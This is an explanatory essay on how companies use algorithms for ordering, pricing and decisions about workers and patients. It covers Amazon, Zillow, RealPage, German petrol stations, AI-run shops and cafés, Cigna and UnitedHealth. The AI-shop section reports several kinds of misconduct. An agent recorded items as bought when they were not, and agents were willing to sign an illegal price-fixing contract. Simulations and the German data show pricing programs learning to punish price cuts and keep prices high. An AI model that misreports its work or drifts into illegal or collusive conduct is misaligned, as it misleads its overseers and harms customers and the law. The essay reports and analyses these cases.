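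Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning, found that textbook methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products that sold in large numbers. But Amazon had 20 million products, many of which sold only occasionally. His team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with those of Amazon's staff.

This was a backtest, and it had a weakness common in retail. If a manager ordered 50 coats and sold all 50, the sales records don't show whether customers would have bought 80. A formula that would have ordered 80 might look wasteful even if all 80 would have sold.

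At first Amazon's managers saw the forecasts as advice. In 2015 the company began letting the software act and expected managers to leave it alone. Senior executives set high targets for the percentage of retail employees' actions that should be entirely "hands off the wheel". By about 2016, a supplier who wanted to offer a short-term discount entered it in an online portal, which determined whether Amazon accepted the deal and how many units it bought.

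Amazon's managers could easily override the software in the early days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), a Bloomberg report based partly on unnamed current and former employees. For example, a manager could raise an order if a brand told her about an upcoming advertising campaign. Later, anyone who overrode the software had to justify it, and some changes needed approval from a category manager, who ran a whole area of the business. This reversed the practice of having a person approve an algorithm's decisions before they take effect.

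Amazon's practice of discouraging overrides resembles Jim Simons's rule at Renaissance, but a retailer has less reason for it. A manager who hears about an advertising campaign, like the store manager who knew about the fair, has information the algorithm lacks. Amazon could have suppliers enter their campaigns as data. Otherwise, discouraging overrides loses useful information.

Some former managers went to work for brands that wanted help selling on Amazon. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, started a company that provides this help. Amazon, summarising Kantrowitz on its website, says the purpose of the automation was to free people to build new products, not to eliminate jobs. But Bloomberg reported that the retail team, which had created Amazon's two-hour delivery service and cashierless shops, had fewer things to work on by 2018, and that several executives had left or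 changed jobs.

The public evidence on results comes mainly from Amazon and its former employees. Kwon called the automated system "a better model". Amazon says its forecasts became 15 times more accurate within two years of adopting deep learning, a type of machine learning that uses large neural networks. That figure is hard to interpret without a definition of accuracy. It could mean that the average error fell from 45% to 3%, for example, or that some narrower measure improved by a large amount.

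Bloomberg's source also said that Amazon's marketplace, where independent sellers set their own prices, had an operating margin of 10%, compared with 5% for the retail business. This comparison is not a fair test of the software either, because marketplace sellers bear the cost of unsold stock.

A manager who overrides the software and orders too much has to explain her mistake, but she can blame the software if she accepts a bad order. Amazon could therefore meet its hands-off targets even if its managers were withholding good corrections, so a fall in overrides would not show that the software needs less correction.

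### Zillow's homes

Zillow Offers bought homes, had them repaired and resold them. In a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire, Zillow said it had wanted to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker". It hoped to earn money by trading homes quickly, without betting on price changes, but it still had to forecast what each home would sell for after the repairs.

On 17 October 2021, Bloomberg reported that Zillow was pausing new offers on homes for the rest of the year. Zillow blamed a shortage of labour. About two weeks later, it said it would close its home-buying business and cut its workforce of roughly 8,000 by a quarter. By then it was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021).

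Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It predicted a further $240 million to $265 million of losses, mainly on homes it had not yet bought but had presumably agreed to buy. Inman (2021) reported that the home-buying segment lost $422 million in the third quarter.

Zillow's forecasts went wrong quickly. In the shareholder letter, the company said it expected to lose 5% to 7% on homes in the fourth quarter, about 12 percentage points worse than in the second, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* (2021). On a $400,000 home, that is roughly the difference between gaining $24,000 and losing $24,000.

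One explanation is that the market turned. Year-over-year growth in the number of sales of homes priced from $250,000 to $500,000 fell from 48% in May 2021 to about 3% later, according to Bank of America figures in Fortune (2021). Ali Wolf, an economist at the housing research firm Zonda, told Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* (2021) that "COVID broke our models". The market had slowed, but these figures exaggerate the change because sales were low in May 2020, early in the pandemic. They also cover only the number of sales, and prices can keep rising when sales slow.

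Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, blamed forecasting, saying that home prices had been far less predictable than the company had anticipated. A company can also lose money on homes when its model's forecasts are right on average. Suppose three identical homes are each worth $400,000, and the algorithm offers $380,000 for one, $400,000 for another and $420,000 for the third. If the owners know what their homes are worth, the first will refuse and the other two will accept. The company then pays an average of $410,000 for homes worth $400,000, although its average offer was $400,000. A fund buying shares on an exchange is less exposed to this problem because it can see what everyone else is paying.

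Zillow also had an incentive to buy too many homes. It had told investors that the business would be consistently profitable only at a large scale, and the easiest way to buy more homes is to offer more for them. To test this explanation, an outsider would need to know how often staff changed the algorithm's offers, in which direction and on whose instructions, and the company's financial results can't show that.

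The labour shortage Zillow blamed was probably a real part of the problem. The company said limits on its capacity to resell homes had pushed some sales from the third quarter into the fourth. If repairs take six months instead of three, the algorithm has to forecast prices twice as far ahead, and its errors will usually be larger.

These explanations fit together fairly well. The forecasts were poor, the slowdown exposed them and the delays made them worse. But the errors did so much damage because Zillow owned so many homes, and its executives had decided how fast to expand. They also ordered the stop, which was probably right, since Barton thought continuing might endanger the whole company. As with a kill switch, the order prevented new purchases but left Zillow with thousands of homes to sell.

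### RealPage and the effort of saying no

RealPage's software recommends a rent for each flat, which a property manager can accept or decline. The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, alleging that the software used private data from competing landlords and weakened competition between them. The department said a RealPage executive had told a landlord that competitors' data could show when to raise a rent by $50 instead of $10.

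The department's complaint, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), also alleged that two RealPage products made recommendations easy to accept and "more difficult and time-consuming" to decline. RealPage allegedly pushed landlords to turn on auto-accept, a setting that approves recommendations automatically. Its pricing advisers allegedly served as a "check and balance" on property managers so that the managers would accept more recommendations.

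With auto-accept on, rents take effect without anyone approving them first. Otherwise the property manager must approve them, but that approval can become meaningless if declining a rent takes slightly more effort than accepting it. To use invented figures, if accepting 300 rents takes one click and declining each one takes ten minutes, a manager who disagreed with them all would need 50 hours to decline them. At Amazon, overriding the software too rarely mainly risks bad orders, whereas in the rental market, landlords' willingness to charge less than the software recommends helps keep rents down for everyone.

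RealPage denied wrongdoing. Two months before the federal lawsuit, it called similar claims against it "false and misleading", according to ABC News' *Justice Department accuses RealPage of violating antitrust laws*. A spokesperson told Multifamily Dive that the software was "purposely built to be legally compliant".

On 24 November 2025, the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement with RealPage. The settlement still needed a court's approval, and it would resolve the allegations without a finding that they were true. RealPage would have to stop using competitors' private data when calculating rents, and it could train its models on such data only if the data were at least a year old. It would also have to accept a court-appointed monitor and cooperate in the department's case against property managers that had used the software.

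The terms also require that auto-accept work only within limits the user has set, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The software's own limits on price changes must be symmetric, restricting increases as much as decreases. Suppose a program lets a rent rise by $100 a week but fall by only $20. If demand weakens and the right rent drops from $2,000 to $1,900, the program needs five weeks to get there but can return to $2,000 in one. Over a few years of ups and downs, tenants would pay more than under a symmetric limit, even if every forecast were accurate.

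The settlement would give landlords more control over the limits, much as managers at a systematic fund cap the size of each holding. It would not require a person to approve each rent.

### Where the extra profit comes from

A company that earns more after adopting pricing software may be managing its prices better or facing less competition. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, tried to separate these explanations by studying German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. German law requires stations to disclose their prices, which gave the researchers detailed data but also lets the software track every rival's prices.

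Nobody had published a list of the stations that used the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behaviour. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, describe the method in a 2023 article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers tracked four markers: how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, how strongly it responded to oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two markers changed abruptly within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

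Comparing these stations with the others would not isolate the software's effect, because an owner might buy it when a new housing estate was about to bring more customers and raise her margins anyway. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether any one of them would. A brand's head office may help its stations pay for new technology, and that decision has little to do with one station's local customers.

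Using this method, they found that adoption raised margins by about 15%. A station that had been making 8 cents a litre would now make 9.2 cents, a difference drivers might hardly notice. But the increase depended on which other stations had the software.

| Local market | Effect of the software on margins |
|---|---|
| One station, no competitors | No clear increase |
| Two or three stations, only some with the software | No clear increase |
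| Two or three stations, all with the software | Almost 40% higher than where none had it |

Margins did not rise at stations with no competitors. They should have if the software had simply been better at judging demand, so the pattern fits weaker competition much better. It also reduces the concern that a brand might have changed its whole pricing policy when it bought the software, since that would probably have raised margins at isolated stations too.

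The exact figures are less certain than the pattern. An earlier working paper by Assad put the average increase at 9% in markets with competition, and at 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted algorithmic pricing. The researchers also inferred adoption from stations' behaviour, so they probably misclassified some.

Software could weaken competition without any agreement between the owners, because it reacts so fast. Suppose two stations both charge a high price, and each earns $h$ a day. If one undercuts the other, it earns $u$ a day until its rival notices after $t$ days. The rival then cuts its own price, and for $n$ days both earn only $c$. Undercutting is worthwhile if

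$$t\,(u-h)>n\,(h-c).$$

With $h$ at €1,000, $u$ at €1,800, $c$ at €600 and a price war of seven days, undercutting pays if the rival takes more than three and a half days to notice. An owner who checks her rival's sign once a week can easily take longer than that. A program that responds within ten minutes limits the gain from undercutting to about €6, while the price war still costs €2,800. Neither station then has a reason to cut its price, so drivers keep paying the high price.

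The German data contain signs of this behaviour. In markets where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any software company or petrol brand.

Simulations show that algorithms can learn to keep prices high by punishing rivals that cut them, even if no programmer writes the punishment into the code. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues studied programs that learn by trial and error, trying different prices and gradually favouring those that have earned more. Summarising this and similar work, Clark and Ershov report that the programs can learn to punish a price cut for a limited time and then return to the high price.

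Other theoretical studies find that pricing algorithms can strengthen competition, depending on how they learn and which algorithms rivals use. A simulated market is also far simpler than a real one, where new competitors can open and customers change their habits. The simulations show that software could produce the German pattern, and the German data are some evidence that something similar happens in real markets.

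This kind of coordination is hard to prosecute because competition law in most countries focuses on communication between companies. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could instead test an algorithm in simulated markets before a company uses it. A regulator could cut a simulated rival's price and see whether the algorithm responds with a punishment. Few managers would run this test themselves, since an algorithm that fails it may be their most profitable.

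### Language-model agents as shopkeepers

The software at Amazon and the petrol stations does a narrow job many times a day, whereas a language-model agent could in principle run the whole business. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

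Most use of AI agents is outside buying and pricing. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT, 8% in marketing and sales, and only 5% in supply chain or inventory management. Agents in any of these areas may also need a person to approve everything they do. The survey shows little sign of a financial benefit from the growth in agents. In total, 37% of respondents attributed some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before.

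In 2025 Anthropic tested a much more independent agent. With Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, it let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose what to stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people restocked the fridge. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that sold online for $15. It also gave employees a 25% discount, although almost all its customers were employees.

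Andon Labs and Anthropic then gave the agent newer models and better tools, including a display of what it had paid for each item. They also added a second agent as chief executive that could approve or refuse financial requests. Anthropic says in its second *Project Vend* report (2025) that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. It gives much of the credit to a procedure that made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

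The artificial chief executive was less useful. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. Both were also willing to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Approval by a similar model is therefore a weak substitute for approval by someone who might notice problems the first model missed. Anthropic kept a human check on purchases by not giving the shopkeeper access to a payment system.

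In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a gift shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. It gave Luna $100,000 and a debit card and told it to make a profit. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months. But etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 was left after five months, with about $20,000 in revenue and about the same in AI costs.

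The second figure probably leaves out some costs. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month is $37,500. Adding the AI costs and subtracting the revenue would leave the shop with $62,500, before paying for stock or its three employees.

Some of the losses came from ordinary bad decisions. Luna priced a history book at $48 when the usual price was $25. It approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. People at Andon Labs had to intervene several times because the agent didn't reliably follow employment law. Still, a new gift shop with a human manager might also lose money in its first few months, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss Luna caused.

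Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has done no better. Its agent, Mona, once ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). The café spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000 in its first months, according to ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*. The company then switched Mona from a Google model to an OpenAI one, which reduced the orders.

The cuts seem to have gone too far. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, says that to avoid waste, Mona stopped buying fresh food, and that customers who came for lunch walked out. A manager who knew the café would probably have accepted some wasted food to keep its customers. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days it spent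 at least as much on running the AI as it took in.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said in June 2026 that he didn't think people could do much better than the AI running the vending machines that grew out of Project Vend. He guessed that AI was perhaps two years away from running a company like Walmart, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Before that interview, about 25 journalists at Fortune had asked one of his agents to buy supplies for a conference. It lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before. Petersson said that the agent gets overwhelmed when people ask it for a hundred things at once, which a company like Walmart has to handle every minute.

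## Is human review real when algorithms decide about workers and customers?

A company bears the loss when its algorithm orders too many eggs, but an algorithm that wrongly dismisses a driver or ends a patient's insurance cover harms the driver or patient, who may not know that software was involved. Companies accused of leaving such decisions to software usually reply that a person reviews them. Several laws also require a person to take part in individual decisions, unlike the trading rules described earlier.

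### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a warehouse worker normally scans 100 items an hour. One day a conveyor jams for three hours of her eight-hour shift, her average falls to 62.5, and a program recommends dismissing her. A manager has to review the recommendation.

If the reviewer of a warehouse worker's dismissal sees only her average speed, he will probably confirm the dismissal. He also needs information such as a maintenance log showing that a jam slowed her down. He needs time to read the log, enough knowledge of the warehouse to understand it, and the authority to cancel the dismissal. Even then, he may confirm it if his own bonus depends on how many slow workers he removes. A review can fail completely if it lacks any one of information, time, competence, authority or freedom from penalty.

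Time is often the first thing human reviewers lose. Adensamer and colleagues point out that employers expect staff to decide faster with an algorithm's help and also to check its suggestions.

### Dismissals at Amazon, Uber and Ola

In 2019 The Verge reported that Amazon had dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse in about a year for inefficiency. A lawyer for the company had written that its system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. Amazon denied that it dismisses people automatically, and said that supervisors could override the system and that workers received coaching before any dismissal.

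The two accounts are compatible if the system issues the notice and a supervisor may cancel it. The supervisors would then have had authority, but the public evidence doesn't show how long they spent on each case or how many notices they cancelled. Time should not have been an obstacle, since reviewing each of the 300 dismissals for an hour would have taken one person about two months.

Amazon changed the measurement itself in 2021, when it said it would average "time off task", the time when a worker's scanner records no activity, over a longer period. An hour lost to a broken scanner is 10% of a ten-hour shift but 2.5% of a 40-hour week. Averaging over a longer period probably protects workers from a single bad day more reliably than a hurried reviewer would, but it doesn't help someone whose scanner is always slow.

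Several Amazon Flex drivers, who deliver parcels in their own cars as independent contractors, told Bloomberg in 2021 that software had ended their contracts over problems they could not control, such as locked apartment buildings. They said their appeals brought what looked like automated replies. Drivers had ten days to appeal and could then pay $200 to go to arbitration. Amazon called the complaints anecdotal and said it investigated every appeal.

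After Uber closed several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, the drivers got the courts to examine the company's human review of those decisions. In 2021 a Dutch court accepted that two Uber specialists had to agree before an account was closed. But in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff's part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. Requiring two reviewers to agree adds little if both see the same fraud warning and neither speaks to the driver.

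In a parallel case, the same court required Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, to give drivers information about its automated systems, including a score for how likely each driver was to commit fraud. In both cases, the drivers mainly won access to information. Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "meaningful human review", and stressed that the case concerned only a few drivers. In October 2023, a court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with part of the ruling.

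### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. A system called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna would pay for. If they did not match, a doctor could reject the claim along with many others in one batch, without opening the patient's file.

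Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. Spending two minutes on each file would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna's doctors had the competence and the authority to approve a claim, but 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file.

Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it used PxDx for low-cost procedures that patients had already had, so a rejection did not stop anyone's treatment. A rejection could still leave the patient with the bill. Cigna's defence of the software is reasonable, because comparing a diagnosis with a list may not require a doctor. But it doesn't explain what the doctor's signature added. Cigna could have acknowledged that software made these decisions and used its doctors' time for appeals.

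In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, patients sued Cigna over its use of algorithms. Georgetown Law tracks this case and others about insurers' algorithms. Cigna was still fighting the suit in late October 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The same newsletter describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered him under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public insurance for older people. It paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023 his estate and another family sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to end coverage.

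nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing facility. The program came from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020. An employee called a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, follows each patient's progress.

UnitedHealth Group replies in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that care coordinators may approve further care but not refuse it. If a coordinator can't establish that the care is medically necessary, one of about 122 doctors reviews the patient's records, and only these doctors can end coverage. They apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. New doctors get eight to twelve weeks of training. If this account is accurate, the reviewers have the information,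 competence and authority they need. UnitedHealth does not say how many cases each doctor handles, so it is harder to judge whether they have enough time.

The program could still affect the outcome, because coordinators use it to help decide when to review each patient. Suppose nH Predict estimates 14 days for one patient and 28 for another, and a coordinator schedules each review for the day before the estimated period ends. The first patient risks losing coverage two weeks earlier than the second. Even if the doctor never sees the estimates and judges both patients correctly at the time of review, the program has influenced when those reviews happen. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement.

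How freely coordinators can use that judgement is in dispute. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal naviHealth documents set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the program's estimates, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Such a target would give coordinators a strong reason not to disagree with the program, even though they could.

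In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents that might settle whether its human review was real. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators, whether it designed the nH Predict program to replace doctors' decisions, and what its internal AI Review Board did. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the program's source code, data or rules. That limit is sensible for judging the review, since the code would not show whether a coordinator was afraid to contradict the program.

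The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and its nH Predict program. Other things changed with the new contractor, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase the program caused.

The court has not decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. The surviving claims are narrower than the publicity suggests. UnitedHealth promised in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the families argue that it broke that promise. If they win, they will have shown that the wrong party decided, but not necessarily that the program's estimates were bad. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, has said the company does not use the tool to make coverage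 decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

A trial is at least a year away. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026), the judge handling the timetable, gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. The court has issued four more scheduling orders since, according to Georgetown Law, so those dates may have moved. In August UnitedHealth tried to add a new defence, based on a doctrine that limits damages claims over prices a regulator has approved. The families objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. The company filed an amended answer in September, so the court presumably allowed the change.

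### What appeals reveal

In their complaint, the families allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed these denials, and that those who did won about 90% of their appeals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure is not the program's error rate, although people have quoted it as one.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), gives better figures. It covers requests for admission to nursing facilities made to 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of the requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals and won 95% of those appeals.

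Out of every 1,000 refusals, then, patients appealed 180 and won 171. If the insurers were wrong in all 171 cases and right in all 820 that nobody appealed, about 17% of refusals were mistaken. If the unappealed refusals were mistaken as often as the appealed ones, 95% were. Some reversals may reflect new medical records rather than an initial mistake. Even the lower figure would be poor for decisions about whether a sick person can enter a nursing facility.

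naviHealth processed half of all the requests and refused 14%, more than other contractors or the insurers that did the work themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. This is not a measure of nH Predict either. UnitedHealth Group says naviHealth's coordinators stopped using the program for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the period the inspector studied, and that its doctors never relied on it to refuse them. But if that is true, doctors made these refusals without the program's help, and patients who appealed still won nearly every time. Removing the algorithm does not guarantee a good review.

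### What the law requires

As of December 2026, four laws in Europe and California bear directly on these cases, though two of them do not yet apply.

| Law | Whom it protects | What people must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Anyone facing a significant decision based solely on automated processing | Intervene if the person asks, and consider objections | Since May 2018 |
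| Platform Work Directive (EU) | People who work through digital platforms, employed or not | Take every decision to restrict, suspend or close an account | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act (EU) | People affected by high-risk systems, including many used for hiring, dismissal and credit | Oversee the system, with the ability to override or stop it | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
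| SB 947 (California) | Employees facing discipline or dismissal | Corroborate any decision based primarily on a program's output | 1 July 2027 |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

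Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies an incentive to add a person who changes nothing. The EU Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score while the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply even if a bank employee signs the refusal. How much reliance counts as strong will depend on the facts, so the same score could be covered when one lender uses it but not when another does.

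The Platform Work Directive comes closest to covering everything a reviewer needs. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. Those staff need competence, training and the authority to override decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Workers can ask for a review of an important decision, and the platform must reply with reasons within two weeks. But a directive takes effect mainly through national law, so a driver whose government missed the December deadline generally can't enforce it directly against a private company.

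Under the AI Act, companies that supply high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. Companies that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act sets no minimum time for reviewing a case. The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, before they took effect.

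Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 947, on 30 September 2026, as CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it *primarily*, a term the statute does not define, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer can't use it if that reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

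The reviewer may corroborate the result with the same data that produced it. In the warehouse example, a manager could open the scanning records, confirm that the worker averaged 62.5 items an hour, and approve the dismissal without learning about the jam. The law also permits the manager to consult other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews, but apparently does not require it if the data support the result.

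The employer must tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The worker can also ask for a description of the data about her. These rights may help her more than the corroboration, because she knows that the conveyor jammed. Flex drivers would get none of this while they remain contractors. A broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have protected contractors and covered hiring and promotion.

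### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He concluded that people mostly can't, and that requiring them to try may do harm.

Some of Green's evidence comes from experiments he ran with Yiling Chen, in which members of the public predicted the behaviour of criminal defendants with the help of a risk score. Their predictions were less accurate than the score alone, and they were poor at judging both the score's accuracy and their own. Using the score led them to raise their predictions of risk for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. Other research Green reviewed found that explaining an algorithm's advice often makes people more likely to accept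 it, whether or not it is right, so giving a reviewer more information about the algorithm may not help.

Green also argues that if a law treats human oversight as a safeguard, an agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm and point to the person checking it. When something goes wrong, that person may take the blame for a system she did not choose. Green would instead make an agency justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before adopting the algorithm.

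The evidence is strongest for people who see a steady stream of cases with a score attached. According to Hindi (2025), in *Green*, Green made a similar point in 2025, noting that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases. That describes Cigna's doctors well, but it applies less to professionals such as the child-welfare staff in the first section, who overruled faulty scores sensibly. Members of the public in an experiment also lack a judge's training, although training does not remove time pressure.

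Green wrote about governments, and his remedy would need changes to work for companies, because voters can't approve the software an insurer buys. A regulator could still demand evidence that an insurer's reviewers catch errors, perhaps by adding some wrongly refused claims to the reviewers' caseload and counting how many they find.

### Appeals and responsibility

Defenders of human review can accept much of this evidence and still want a person involved, because an appeal differs from a routine check. Suppose 2% of an algorithm's decisions are wrong. A reviewer who checks them all sees 49 correct decisions for every mistake and soon comes to expect the algorithm to be right. If half of appealed decisions are wrong, the reviewer has good reason to read each file carefully. The person affected also supplies information the algorithm lacked, such as the date of the conveyor jam. The reversals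 in the inspector general's report are consistent with this argument.

An appeal also gives people someone who must answer them. The warehouse worker may want her employer to hear her explanation and give its reasons, which would be valuable even if the reviewer were no more accurate than the program. But holding a reviewer responsible is fair only if that person could have decided otherwise. Adensamer and colleagues argue that employees must have the skills and knowledge to question a system before anyone holds them responsible for its decisions. If a doctor has one second to review each claim, responsibility belongs mainly to whoever set her caseload.

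Appeals do little to help people who don't file them. A patient just out of hospital may be too ill to appeal, or may assume that the insurer is right. An insurer could look for these mistakes by having independent doctors recheck a random sample of unappealed refusals. Based on the inspector general's figures, anywhere from about 17% to 95% of all refusals could be mistaken. If the doctors checked 100 unappealed refusals and found 30 mistakes, the best estimate would be about 42%, and the insurer would know that most of its mistakes were never appealed.

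## Do managers improve results when they override algorithms?

A reviewer can improve an algorithm's decisions only by changing some of them, and any change might make a decision worse. How much she should change them depends on how accurate she and the algorithm are, and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Combining two forecasts

Suppose a model and a store manager both forecast how many units of a product will sell. Neither is too high or too low on average, and their errors are independent. The standard deviation of the error is 10 units for the model and 20 for the manager. If the store averages the two forecasts and gives the manager's a weight of $w$, the combined error has a standard deviation of

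$$\sqrt{(1-w)^2\times10^2+w^2\times20^2}.$$

The best weight for the manager's forecast is 20%, which reduces the error from 10 to 8.9. Her errors are twice as large as the model's, but she still improves the forecast because some of her errors cancel some of the model's. Any weight above 40% makes the combined forecast less accurate than the model alone. Equal weights raise the error to 11.2, and using only her forecast raises it to 20.

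If the model predicts sales of 100 and the manager expects 150, the store should therefore plan for 110. But a manager who can override the model may well enter 150.

The benefit also depends on the manager and the model making independent errors. If both rely on the same sales reports, they will often be wrong in the same direction. Once the correlation between their errors reaches 0.5, the best weight on her forecast is zero. To improve on the model, she needs information it lacks, and she usually needs to change its forecast by less than she would like.

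### Two experiments with car parts

A retailer of replacement car parts tested whether its merchants, the staff who decide what its shops stock, improved on a data-driven tool that flagged products for removal from particular shops. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of shops and let merchants overrule it in the rest. Kesavan and Kushwaha found that the merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77% (*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, 2020).

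But the merchants' overrides raised profit on products in the growth stage. The tool has little sales history for a new part, while a merchant may know that the cars it fits are becoming popular. Overrides lost money on mature and declining products. The sales history of a part that has sold for fifteen years already reflects most of what a merchant knows about it.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that profit at a spare-parts chain was 4.92% higher when merchants could make adjustments than under full automation, the opposite of the 2020 study's overall result. These merchants changed the demand forecast that an algorithm then used to manage stock, whereas the merchants in the 2020 study overruled the tool's recommendation itself. Correcting an input may be safer because the software still does the calculations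 that follow. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this may not fully explain the conflicting results.

An appendix to the 2025 paper gives a condition for when an adjustment makes forecasts less variable around true demand. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and let $\eta$ be the merchant's change to the forecast. The change reduces the variance of the error only if

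$$\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon,\eta)<-\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(\eta).$$

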